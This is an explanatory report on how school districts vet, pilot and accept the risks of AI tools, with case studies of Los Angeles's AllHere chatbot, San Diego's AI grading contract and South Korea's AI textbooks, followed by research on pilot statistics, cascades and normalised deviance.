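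Chris Whiteley, a senior engineer whom AllHere had laid off in April, went public on 1 July. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports his claim that the chatbot attached pupils' personal information to every request, even when irrelevant. In response to "Hello", it retrieved a pupil's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley also said that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad and that other companies logged the data. Source code he shared with The 74, an education news site, set out how foreign servers processed the requests. He later said that if a mother asked about one child's timetable, the software processed data on all her children.

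Whiteley had already emailed the district, its inspector general and state officials, and he says none of them replied. The inspector general's investigators interviewed him the day after the story appeared, according to *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024).

Whiteley's account remains an allegation. Carvalho said AllHere had denied it to the district, and Whiteley knew of no breach that had exposed anyone's data, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force* (2024). Carvalho promised a task force that would finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore (2026) found in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that the task force had published nothing 19 months later, and that the inspector general's reports for 2024 and 2025 did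 not mention AllHere. No published investigation has established that pupils' data was misused, though the Federation of American Scientists treats it as a fact.

### Two criminal investigations

Federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin in November 2024 with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The alleged victims are AllHere's investors, not the school district, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). Prosecutors say she obtained nearly $10 million, partly by telling investors that AllHere had earned $3.7 million in 2020 when it had earned about $11,000. She pleaded not guilty. By April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case. In March 2026, Keierleber and Moore found no activity in the court file since September 2025.

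The second investigation concerns the district. On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office and the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant who had represented AllHere. Sources told the Miami Herald that the inquiry centred on how Kerr had secured the Los Angeles contract (*Why a consultant with Carvalho ties got her Broward home raided*, 2026). She claims that AllHere owes her a $630,000 commission, about a tenth of the contract's value.

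The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the searches, and he resigned on 21 June. He denies wrongdoing and says he had no part in choosing AllHere. When he resigned, the authorities had not accused him of a crime or said what they were investigating, according to *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (Associated Press, 2026). The Herald reported after the searches that prosecutors had not charged Kerr.

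A former employee who asked to remain anonymous gave Keierleber and Moore a calendar invitation for a meeting on 18 January 2023, five months before the board's vote. Kerr had invited Smith-Griffin and several senior district staff to discuss AllHere. The reporters could not confirm that the meeting took place. A district may talk to vendors before a tender, but an auditor would want to know whether the other two companies had the same chance.

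### Which check would have caught the problem

Ed did not exist when the board approved the contract, so nobody could have tested it before signing. The same district had bought an unfinished curriculum with its iPads ten years earlier. A district that orders a product that hasn't been built yet can write tests into the contract, then delay the launch and withhold most of the payment until the product passes them.

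| Weakness | Check most likely to reveal it | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor had built nothing similar | Calls to existing customers and a demonstration of earlier work | Before the board's vote |
| The vendor was short of money | Audited accounts, updated before large payments | Possibly before the vote |
| The chatbot allegedly sent too much pupil data | A trial with invented pupils, recording everything that leaves the system | When the first version ran |
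| The district could not run Ed alone | A rehearsal without the vendor's staff | Before the launch |

If Whiteley is right, the data test would have been easy. A tester could have invented a pupil, typed "Hello" and read the outgoing message. The district kept the rights to the chatbot under the contract, which should have helped it insist on access to the code.

The written promises were fairly strong, but someone needed to compare them with the running system. AllHere had agreed to follow the district's security policies and not to store pupil data outside the United States without written consent. A vendor might argue that processing data abroad is not storing it there, though a district official told the Los Angeles Times that the conduct Whiteley described would breach the contract. The contract also said Ed should "seamlessly integrate" with the district's central pupil database, but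 a spokesperson later said there had been no direct integration.

A check of AllHere's finances might have worked, but was less certain to. The district says nobody made it aware of any red flags, which leaves unclear how hard it looked for them. Prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin set up a fake email account in the name of AllHere's financial consultant and used it to send investors false records. Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says* reports that, according to the indictment, investors and an independent accounting eventually found the irregularities. A district that relied on the company's own figures could have been fooled too. A performance bond, under which an insurer pays if the vendor fails to finish, would have given the insurer a financial reason to look closely at the company.

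Checking AllHere's references would have given Los Angeles a mixed picture. Miami-Dade, Carvalho's former district, had awarded AllHere a contract in October 2022 and eventually paid it about $1.6 million. The chatbot worked and had more than 3,000 users before the company folded, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. A call to Miami-Dade in spring 2023 might have drawn a good review. But that contract was for messages to struggling pupils, so Los Angeles should have known that AllHere had not yet built anything on the scale of Ed. People of Color in Tech's *30 Under 30 Founder Faces Fraud, Identity Theft Charges* (2024) reports that prosecutors also say Smith-Griffin claimed customers she did not have, including New York City's schools. If she made that claim to Los Angeles, which nobody has alleged, a call to New York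 could have exposed it.

The exit terms gave the district limited protection. The district owned Ed and stopped paying when AllHere collapsed, but it could not keep the chatbot running without AllHere's moderators. It was also due a 2% royalty if other districts adopted the tool. This created a small conflict of interest, because the district was responsible for judging Ed and stood to gain from its reputation.

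### Pressure, fraud or both

The district was clearly under pressure to adopt Ed. Carvalho previewed it in his annual speech in summer 2023, soon after the vote, so any later delay would have been a public embarrassment. Experts interviewed by Education Week blamed an overambitious timetable, a poorly defined problem and an inexperienced vendor. Pressure could explain why the district launched Ed without finding the alleged data problem. But EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) reports that the district says it closely reviewed the platform's privacy throughout development. No dated record shows that anyone shortened that review to meet the launch date.

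If prosecutors prove fraud, it would help explain why AllHere's collapse surprised the district, since deception may have hidden the company's finances. Haste and inexperience most plausibly explain the alleged data problem, which fraud would not explain. In that case, a chatbot retrieved a pupil's grades in response to a greeting, and Whiteley attributed this to executives who did not understand how to protect data.

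A third possible explanation is favouritism in the tender, which the public evidence can neither confirm nor rule out. Districts usually guard against it by scoring bids, which works only if the scorers are honest. *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme* (Blume, 2026) describes an unrelated lawsuit in which Los Angeles Unified alleges that a manager took $3 million in kickbacks after giving a technology company high scores. Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that districts should involve several people in vetting rather than rely on a trusted person's recommendation.

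The bid documents, including the district's assessment of AllHere's qualifications, could clear up much of this. The news site The 74 requested them in September 2024. In February 2026, the district wrote to ask whether it still wanted them.

### An AI tool inside a larger contract

In summer 2023, San Diego's school board approved a broad contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin that included AI software for suggesting grades on pupils' writing. The vote was unanimous and without discussion, and covered more than 70 other items. A year later, a high school teacher told reporters that the software saved her time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave pupils the wrong grade. Two board members then said they had not known that the district had signed a contract involving AI, according to The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*.

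Missing information and an overloaded agenda explain the San Diego lapse better than the growing pressure to adopt AI, which the people The Markup interviewed linked to both California cases. The San Diego board could hardly have felt pressure to buy a tool it didn't know about. Pressure may have affected the publisher, though, because publishers face market pressure to add AI to existing products, according to Alix Gallagher, a Stanford education policy specialist.

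Staff can remedy this at almost no cost by stating on the cover sheet of every contract whether the product includes AI, what the AI does, and whether it affects grades, discipline or placement. If it does affect any of these, the contract should come off the list the board approves without debate. This disclosure would not have revealed the wrong grades. To find those, teachers would have had to mark a sample of essays themselves and compare the results. It also would not cover AI features that a publisher adds after approval.

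### Sharing the work, and sharing its mistakes

Few districts can do all this alone. Allentown's superintendent said her district had built strong capacity for it but would still welcome state help. The California Student Privacy Alliance helps districts by offering a common privacy agreement and a searchable database of the vendors that have signed it. A vendor that signs with one district can also offer the same terms to other districts, which accept by signing. Those districts don't have to negotiate from scratch, and even one without a lawyer gets a decent agreement.

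The agreement covers only privacy promises, not whether a chatbot gives children dangerous advice or whether the company can pay its staff. Other badges have similar limits. A technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested that schools work with groups such as Project Unicorn, but that project mainly assesses whether products can exchange data with one another. A board should ask what each badge covers before counting it as a safety check.

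A state could go further by testing products itself and publishing a list. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar, with state checklists, technical help for districts, and a public repository of assessments for high-risk systems. This could save a lot of time. If 200 districts each spent 10 hours reviewing the same tool, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. If a state team instead spent 200 hours on a much deeper review and each district added two hours of local checks, the total would be 600 hours.

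A shared review can lead every district to make the same mistake. Suppose any single review has a 30% chance of missing a serious defect. If the 200 districts review the tool independently, about 60 will miss the defect, and some of the other 140 may warn them. With one shared review, there is a 30% chance that all 200 miss it. The average number of exposed districts is the same, so sharing makes pupils safer only if the deeper review misses fewer defects or the local checks catch some of what it misses.

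With a common agreement, there may have been no deeper review. The first district may have checked only that the vendor signed, and later districts may have relied on the first district's signature. A board in a hurry can then point to an approved agreement for a product nobody has tested. An auditor can find this out by asking who last tested the tool, when, and in which version.

Each district also has to do some checks itself, because the risk depends on how it sets up the tool and what it connects to the tool. With Ed, the alleged danger came from the pupil records that Los Angeles had linked to the chatbot, which a review of AllHere's text messages in Miami would not have covered.

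## Running a pilot that can end in refusal

A district can find risks that a shared review misses by letting a few classes use the tool first. This pilot is a safety check only if its results could lead the district to reject the tool. Many pilots don't meet that condition, because the district has already decided to buy and is using the first classrooms to practise the rollout.

### What to settle before the first lesson

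Suppose a district wants to try an AI reading tutor for a term in 12 of its 24 sixth-grade classrooms. It should first write down a question that could have an unwelcome answer, such as whether pupils with the tutor gain more on the spring reading test than pupils without it. Asking how best to help teachers use the tutor is also useful, but that question assumes the district will buy it.

The other 12 classrooms are the comparison group, and the district should draw lots to decide which classrooms get the tutor. If it asks for volunteers, the keenest teachers will get it and the pilot will partly measure their enthusiasm. If parents object that leaving out half the pupils is unfair, the district can explain that nobody knows yet which half is better off, and that the second group can have the tutor later if it works.

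The district also needs to measure harm, because reading scores won't reveal a leaked record or a cruel reply. It could log every harmful answer, every exposure of pupil data and every lesson lost to a fault, and ask pupils as well as teachers what went wrong. It should decide in advance which of these would end the pilot early. One leaked psychological report might stop it the same day, while ten lost lessons might only pause it. The stopping rule should cover only harm, because a district that checks scores every week and stops at the first good result will often mistake a lucky week for a real gain.

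The person who judges the results should have no stake in them, which rules out the vendor and the office that proposed the purchase. A nearby university or another district's research staff could judge them. The board should set its decision for a date after the results are due, and the licence should lapse on that date unless the board votes to buy. Northern Ireland's Education Authority got this order wrong when it planned to expand Copilot while a study of the tool's impact was still under way.

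Adoption pressure can stop a pilot from working as a check, even if the pilot continues. This can happen when principals in the comparison group ask for the tool early, a vendor's discount expires before the results arrive, or the superintendent announces a success at the halfway point. An auditor can look for all three in dated emails and minutes.

### What a pilot without incidents can rule out

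Pilots reveal common problems well and rare ones badly. Suppose 300 pupils use a chatbot for a term and none has a serious incident, such as a reply that encourages self-harm. If each pupil's true risk is p, the chance that all n pupils escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest risk that still fits the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

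The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up very slightly. With 300 pupils, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%.

| Pupils in the pilot, none with an incident | The true rate could still be | Pupils affected in a system of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40 |

These are the highest rates the pilot cannot rule out, and the true rate may be zero. But a pilot can easily have no incidents even when the danger is real. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a pilot with 300 pupils has a 74% chance of having no incidents, while the full system would have about 400.

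The calculation assumes that staff notice every incident, that pilot pupils resemble the others and use the same version of the tool for the same length of time, and that incidents affect pupils independently. Real pilots break most of these assumptions, usually in ways that make the tool look safer than it is. If staff notice only half the incidents, the limit doubles to 2%, or 8,000 pupils. If the pilot lasted ten weeks and the risk continues at the same level, the limit for a 40-week school year is nearly 4%. If a wrong setting exposes a whole class at once, the effective sample is 12 classes rather than 300 pupils, so up to about 22% of classes could be affected.

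A pilot would need about 30,000 pupils without an incident to rule out a harm that affects one pupil in 10,000, and most districts have fewer pupils than that. A smaller district can look for such harms by having adults type the risky questions that few children would ask in any given term. It can also count near misses, which are more frequent than serious incidents. A very large district can expand in stages of perhaps 300, 3,000 and 30,000 pupils, deciding again at each stage whether to continue.

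### South Korea's AI textbooks

In January 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that AI textbooks would enter schools in 2025. The software was meant to diagnose each pupil's level, recommend exercises, answer questions and show teachers and parents the pupil's progress. Park and Cho (2023) reported in *Minister turns to AI classes to cool competition in education* that Education Minister Lee Ju-ho hoped it would reduce inequality and families' heavy reliance on private tuition.

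The state auditor later examined how the ministry had reached its decision. According to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, the ministry had made the decision in seven internal meetings. It held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings around its announcements that February and June, but did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory.

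In *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (June 2023), the ministry's detailed plan, officials warned against repeating the failed optimism that had greeted previous technologies. They also recorded that 296 research schools had tried an earlier generation of digital textbooks, without AI, between 2014 and 2017. The trial included a study of the textbooks' effects, and ordinary schools received them in 2018. Even after this trial, only 15.2% of middle school pupils and 8.7% of high school pupils opened the digital textbooks in 2022. One weakness officials listed was that the textbooks differed too little from paper ones.

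The ministry's plan for the AI textbooks included no comparable trial. It called for a review, mostly by teachers, of whether the products worked reliably and suited lessons. That review was to run from September 2024 to February 2025, but schools were to choose their textbooks in September and October, so most of it would have come too late to inform their choice. The ministry scheduled its main monitoring, with 880 teachers, and its studies of results for after the launch.

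### A timetable with no room for a trial

In January 2025 the lawmaker Kang Kyung-sook asked the minister why he was in such a hurry. Rest of World, a news site on technology outside the West, reported her comparison of the two timelines. She said print textbooks take 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for schools, a total of 33 months. The AI textbooks, which no school had used before, had 12 months for development, three for review and three for preparation, a total of 18.

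Publishers also lost part of their development time. The ministry invited them to submit textbooks on 31 August 2023 but did not supply key technical specifications until December. They then had to redesign systems they had already begun, and the auditor warned that this risked delays and lower quality.

By October 2024, the regional superintendents of education were asking for a slower pace from 2026 onwards. Lee agreed to reconsider the later subjects, but not the 2025 launch. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"* quotes him explaining that certification would settle the list of publishers by the end of November, "so changes are not possible". He was using the certification review as a reason to keep the launch date, when it should have been able to delay the launch.

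Certification finished on 29 November 2024, about three months late and three months before the school year began. Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics* reports that 76 textbooks from 12 applicants passed. On the same day, the ministry dropped AI textbooks for Korean language and for technology and home economics, and postponed those for elementary and middle school social studies and science by a year. The superintendents' request therefore stopped some premature deployment without any pilot results.

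### What South Korea had tested

Accounts differ on whether there was a pilot, but both can be true because they concern different products. *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*, written by two World Bank education specialists before the launch, draws on a ministry document to describe trials of AI courseware and textbook "prototypes" in selected schools. The auditor found that the ministry had held no pilot.

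The ministry had results for other AI teaching software from 1,049 pupils at schools it had designated to lead on digital teaching. Asia Business Daily reports that their average score for using learning strategies rose from 3.55 to 3.86, and for self-regulation from 3.59 to 3.71. These scores measure how pupils study, not how much maths or English they know, and the newspaper mentions no comparison group.

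No school could have tried a certified textbook before the end of November 2024, and the three months left before rollout included the winter holidays. The certifiers had checked the content for accuracy and the software for reliability. Hong (2026) reports in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* that teachers had some chance to review the products, but the auditor judged those reviews insufficient. So schools had tried related software and perhaps early versions, but nobody had piloted the textbooks that pupils received.

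Some later reports call the first term of real use a pilot. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, writes that schools "piloted" the books that spring, and Financial News' *AI Textbook, Ultimately Loses Textbook Status* (2025) refers to "trial operations". But by then thousands of schools had the textbooks, and the ministry had not chosen a comparison group or a decision date.

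### From compulsory to optional

The ministry had told publishers in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt an AI textbook, and in November 2024 it sent regional education offices a manual for compulsory selection. The same month, a teachers' union and civic groups sued the minister for abuse of authority. The opposition-controlled National Assembly passed a bill to strip the products of textbook status, but the acting president vetoed it. In January 2025 the ministry made adoption voluntary for one year.

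Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide* reports that 17.2% of schools had completed the adoption process by mid-February. The share was 50% in Daegu and 1% in Sejong. Schools in both cities had the same products to choose from, so regional politics and encouragement probably explain more of the gap than the textbooks do.

The textbooks came into use in March 2025 for maths, English and computing in selected grades, and about 37% of schools used them that term. The auditor found that between March and the end of May, an average of 8.1% of pupils in adopting schools used them on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. In a survey of 513 maths and English teachers at these schools, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. The most common reason, which 53% of non-users gave, was that the textbooks offered little beyond a digital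 copy of the paper book. The ministry had identified the same weakness in its previous digital textbooks two years earlier.

A modest pilot would very likely have found this. If 60% of 300 pupils had not logged in, the margin of error would have been about six percentage points either way, or somewhat more because pupils in the same class behave alike. The same pilot could not have ruled out a serious harm affecting one pupil in 100.

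On 4 August 2025, after a new president who had promised to end the policy took office, the National Assembly limited the legal definition of textbooks to printed books and e-books. AI textbooks became optional teaching material and lost the funding that came with textbook status. Adoption fell to 19% that autumn. The Assembly had asked for the audit in February but voted four months before the auditor published it in December. AI textbooks gained and lost their status as textbooks without a controlled test of whether they helped or harmed pupils.

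### The case for the textbooks

The ministry argued that teachers could not give every pupil in a class individual attention, and that captions and translations would help pupils with disabilities and those from immigrant families. It had trained 10,000 lead teachers, was training another 150,000, and said the grades involved had all the devices they needed. Lee called the moment a "golden time" to transform classrooms.

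Publishers defended the products as well as their investment. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing told Rest of World that familiar devices kept pupils awake and willing to take part, and that the issue had become overly politicised. He has a point about the politics. The first term coincided with a presidential impeachment and an election, and teachers had little reason to build lessons around a product that might soon lose its funding, so low use is an imperfect measure of quality.

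In a survey by publishers and their trade association, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). But only 14.5% of the teachers in the auditor's survey were still using them, and people who keep using a product tend to like it. One elementary teacher told Rest of World that the textbooks had saved him time and helped struggling pupils, but he blamed their failure on haste and thought the government should have tested them first.

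### Who paid for the reversal

Hong reports from the audit that the government spent 1.41 trillion won (about $900 million) preparing for AI textbooks between 2023 and 2025. Some of that went on equipment and training that schools can still use. Publishers say they invested another 800 billion won, largely because the ministry had promised them a compulsory market. More than ten of them sued the ministry for about 200 billion won in June 2026 and have also filed a constitutional complaint against the 2025 law. That July, a Seoul court dismissed an earlier case against voluntary adoption without ruling on its merits, according to 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하* (2026).

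The damage to publishers has lasted. 박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, reported in late November that several had cut developers. Visang Education had reduced its research spending by 37.3% in a year when its sales and profits grew, and i-Scream Media had reduced its by 66%. Schools were hurt too, as some had planned autumn lessons around textbooks they could no longer fund. The elementary teacher said he and his colleagues no longer trusted the government.

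A trial would have cost much less. The audit put subscription fees for 2025 at 336.1 billion won. If that covered all 11,785 schools, a one-year trial in 296 of them, the number that tested the earlier digital textbooks, would have cost roughly 8 billion won in fees. Publishers would still have had to build something to test, but the ministry could have paid a few of them to do so without promising anything beyond the trial.

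### Why the ministry skipped the pilot

Adoption pressure is the best explanation for the missing pilot. The textbooks were a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol. In *AI digital textbooks* (Jang, 2023), the vice minister described his ministry as preparing the "world's first nationwide introduction". A careful two-year trial might have let another country launch first. The ministry fixed the launch date before it had technical standards, and kept to it when certification ran late.

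The same ministry had also tested its previous digital textbooks for years before general use. Officials and governments had changed in between, so the comparison is imperfect, but the ministry clearly knew how to organise a school trial. With its budget and network of lead schools, it almost certainly had the means to run one. It lacked information about the finished textbooks mainly because its own timetable left no time to collect any. The audit findings reported in the press concern haste, poor consultation and funding, not fraud.

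Ko Min-jung, an opposition lawmaker, wanted a decision only after pilots had produced verified results, and she believes the government blocked such research, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. If documents confirm this, the ministry avoided a pilot, which is more serious than running out of time for one.

The auditor asked the minister to take three steps that require no expertise in AI: run pilots before introducing any new type of textbook, set technical standards before inviting submissions, and consult the regional offices that would have to pay.

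### Pilots built to inform a decision

Sumner County in Tennessee took a much smaller first step. Stateline reports that before trying Coursemojo, the district wanted to find out whether AI could give pupils immediate feedback and help teachers see where pupils were struggling during a lesson. Five days in one classroom can show that pupils can log in and that the feedback makes sense, but they provide almost no evidence about safety, since a class of 25 could have no incidents even if the risk were above 10%.

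The second step put the tool in half of the sixth-grade classrooms, which was enough to inform a decision and left the other half for comparison. The superintendent said that the district kept the tool, but not how it chose the classrooms, what it measured or what it found. Outsiders can see that Sumner could still refuse the tool after the pilot, but they cannot tell whether the results justified buying it.

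England is trying something similar nationally. Its £23 million testbed will run for four years in more than 1,000 schools and colleges, according to Chantler-Hicks (2026) in *£23m expansion of school edtech and AI pilot*. It grew out of a nine-month pilot, but she found it unclear how many schools took part. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* sets out two stages. A research partner will carry out up to 100 rapid evaluations, and the foundation will then spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials, or other robust evaluations, of the most promising tools. Fifteen evaluations would average about £470,000 each, slightly more than the grant for the foundation's trial of the lesson planner Aila.

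The second stage matters because quick studies of many products will produce some false successes. If all 100 tools were useless and the government judged each by one statistical test, two or three would still appear to work. If those then went through an independent trial, the chance that any of them passed would be about 6%.

The testbed has weaknesses as a safety check. Its stated priorities are workload, pupils' results and inclusion, with no separate measure of harm. Schools can still buy a tool that fails. When Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, announced the programme, she looked forward to the best products "rising to the top" so that the government could spread them, which puts some pressure on the evaluators to find winners. Japan's education ministry kept safety more visible in five trials of AI built for schools, which ran from July 2025 to February 2026. In its report,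 MEXT (2026) treats compliance with safety and governance rules as a separate result from whether the tools solved educational problems.

### How often pilots end in refusal

Sumner County and Northern Ireland both went ahead after their pilots, and the English academy trust that vets tools centrally gave researchers no example of refusing a tool because of concerns about pupils' learning. Few refusals after school AI pilots seem to be publicly documented, but nobody appears to track how often they happen.

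The public record probably makes refusals look rarer than they are. Vendors advertise successful pilots and keep quiet about failed ones, and a district that tries a free tool in three classrooms and then drops it has no reason to announce it. A low refusal rate can be a good sign if the district screens out bad tools before any pupil uses them, but it is a bad sign if the people running the pilot proposed the tool or if all the teachers in it volunteered.

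A board member can check whether a district's pilots can end in refusal by asking for a list of its last 20, with the date of each decision and the date of the results. If one in five of the piloted tools deserved refusal and the district judged them properly, the chance of it approving all 20 would be only about 1%. A district that did approve all 20 should be able to show which tools it turned away before the pilot stage. If it turned none away, its pilots have probably been the first stage of a rollout.

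## Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk

Even a well-run pilot can't rule out rare harms, so someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A school board can make this decision without realizing it, as San Diego's did with its AI grading software.

### What to put in writing

In American federal agencies, a named senior official must accept the remaining risk before a computer system goes into use. This requirement comes from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The official can attach conditions and an end date, and list events that would trigger a new review. School districts don't have to follow the guide, but they can use a similar process.

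Suppose a district is considering Gaggle, software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. The district could record its decision in vague or specific terms.

| What the record covers | Too vague to use | Specific enough to act on |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | "Privacy concerns" | Staff or outsiders could read what a pupil wrote about abuse, illness or sexuality |
| Who bears it | "The district" | Pupils, above all those whose only computer is a school laptop |
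| Who accepts it | "Approved by leadership" | The school board, by recorded vote, on the advice of a named official |
| What would reverse it | "We will monitor the situation" | Approval ends on 30 June, or sooner if a record leaks or most alerts prove false |

In most districts the price of a contract determines who signs it. But price is a poor guide to risk, since a free chatbot can do more harm than an expensive maths course. It would be better to choose who approves a tool based on the worst harm it could plausibly do. A technology director could approve a lesson planner that handles no pupil data, while the board should decide on a tool that can lead to suspension, a police visit or a forced hospital stay. Under European and British data protection law, if a high risk to people's data remains after all safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts using the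 tool.

As with a pilot, the district should set the end date and the conditions for reversing its decision before launch, when nobody yet has to defend the tool.

### How perceived benefit lowers perceived risk

People who think a technology is useful tend to think it is safe too. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic (1994) linked this to a general feeling about the technology. People who liked it rated its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. But the raters might have weighed the benefits against the risks and given that net judgment when asked about either one.

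In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to test whether feelings drive people's ratings of risk and benefit. If they do, people in a hurry should rely on their feelings more. In the first experiment, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Half had about five seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown, and the rest had no time limit. For each student, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings, where −1 means that riskier items always got lower benefit ratings and 0 means no link. The correlation averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

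The second experiment is closer to a sales presentation. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Texts that praised the benefits lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies.

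The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

If board members react similarly, an exaggerated benefit weakens a check in two ways, by making the delay look worse and the tool look safer. But the students who rated nuclear power had little at stake, while a board has weeks to think and may face lawsuits. Inferring lower risk from greater benefit can also be reasonable, since a company that builds a useful product may be competent at security too. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence that this happens in schools. A simple, direct test would be to give board members the same risk report, attach the vendor's sales case to half of the copies, and compare the two groups' risk ratings.

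### Copying other districts

A board that can't judge a tool may look at what other boards have done. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike for reasons largely unrelated to performance. Laws and funders force them to adopt some of the same practices, and professional training and networks spread others. Organisations also imitate others that seem successful, especially when they are unsure what works. A superintendent who buys what respected neighbouring districts bought will look responsible even if the tool fails. The paper offered hypotheses for others to test, so it doesn't establish how often such imitation happens.

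Imitation can also mislead a board that only wants the right answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) shows how. Suppose districts decide one after another whether to approve a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each forms a private judgement that is right two times in three. Each can see what earlier districts decided but not why, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

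If the tool is bad, the first district judges it wrongly, and so approves it, with probability 1/3. The second district also has a 1/3 chance of misjudging the tool, in which case it agrees with the first and approves. With probability 2/3 it has doubts, which exactly offset the first district's approval, so it tosses a coin. The chance that both approve is therefore

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9, or about 22%

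For a good tool, the same calculation gives 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9, so two approvals are 2.5 times as likely for a good tool as for a bad one. If the third district has doubts of its own, which are twice as likely when the tool is bad, the odds that the tool is good become 2.5 to 2, a probability of about 56%. The third district therefore rationally approves the tool despite its doubts.

The third district would have approved the tool whatever its own review found, so the fourth district learns nothing new from its approval. The fourth district and every one after it are in the same position, so five hundred approvals are no better as evidence than the first two.

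If the first two districts disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the third. Over a long sequence, the chance that districts settle on approving a bad tool is 2/9 ÷ 7/9 = 2/7, or about 29%. That is only slightly lower than the 33% chance of error for one district deciding alone. If nine districts instead shared their private judgements and followed the majority, the chance of error would be about 14%.

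A cascade is also easy to break. If one district publishes an unfavourable review that is as reliable as a single private judgement, the next district with doubts will reject the tool. Publishing reasons helps less if districts copy each other to look responsible, because they may not care about the reasons.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) had students play a version of this game for money, with private clues that were right two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. Unlike the players, districts can phone each other and ask the reasons for a choice. There is little evidence that districts copy each other's AI purchases. A Coursemojo co-founder told Stateline that some districts feel behind, which describes a wish to keep up but doesn't show that any district overrode its own doubts.

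An auditor can test for a cascade by asking the vendor's customers whether they tested the tool themselves or relied on one another.

### How small departures become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the designers expected that hot gas would not damage them. When a ring came back damaged from an early flight, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that it was within a safe margin. Later flights returned with more damage, which looked more acceptable after each safe return. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying because of the cold. Managers at the space agency NASA challenged them, and the company withdrew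 its objection.

Vaughan concluded that managers mostly followed the safety rules, rejecting the popular explanation that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. In her account, pressure from schedules and budgets changed what the people involved considered normal, so gradually over several years that nobody had to order anyone to skip a check. An auditor looking for a single dated record of a skipped check may therefore not find one.

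A school district might finish a privacy review a week after a tool goes live, with no bad consequences. The next year the review is a month late, and by the third year staff complete all the reviews in the summer, after pupils have used the tools. Each delay looks small beside the previous one, so an auditor should compare current practice with the original rule.

Vaughan's evidence comes from one organisation, which she studied because it had a disaster. Many other organisations tolerate small departures from their rules for years without harm. The evidence from education is mostly about people breaking rules knowingly. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), a study of unapproved technology in educational institutions, takes its title from one person's admission of this. The admission shows that rule-breaking has become ordinary for some staff, but not that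 it became so gradually, as Vaughan described. Most of the apps the study identified were free and probably depended on advertising, which encourages companies to collect pupils' data.

### Software that watches pupils' accounts

Pupil monitoring is a hard case because both approving and refusing it could lead to serious harm. Nobody publishes an up-to-date count of the schools that use it, but *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitored pupils online. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that the same researchers found 14 companies selling such services. Of these, 86% monitored pupils around the clock and 71% used AI to flag worrying activity.

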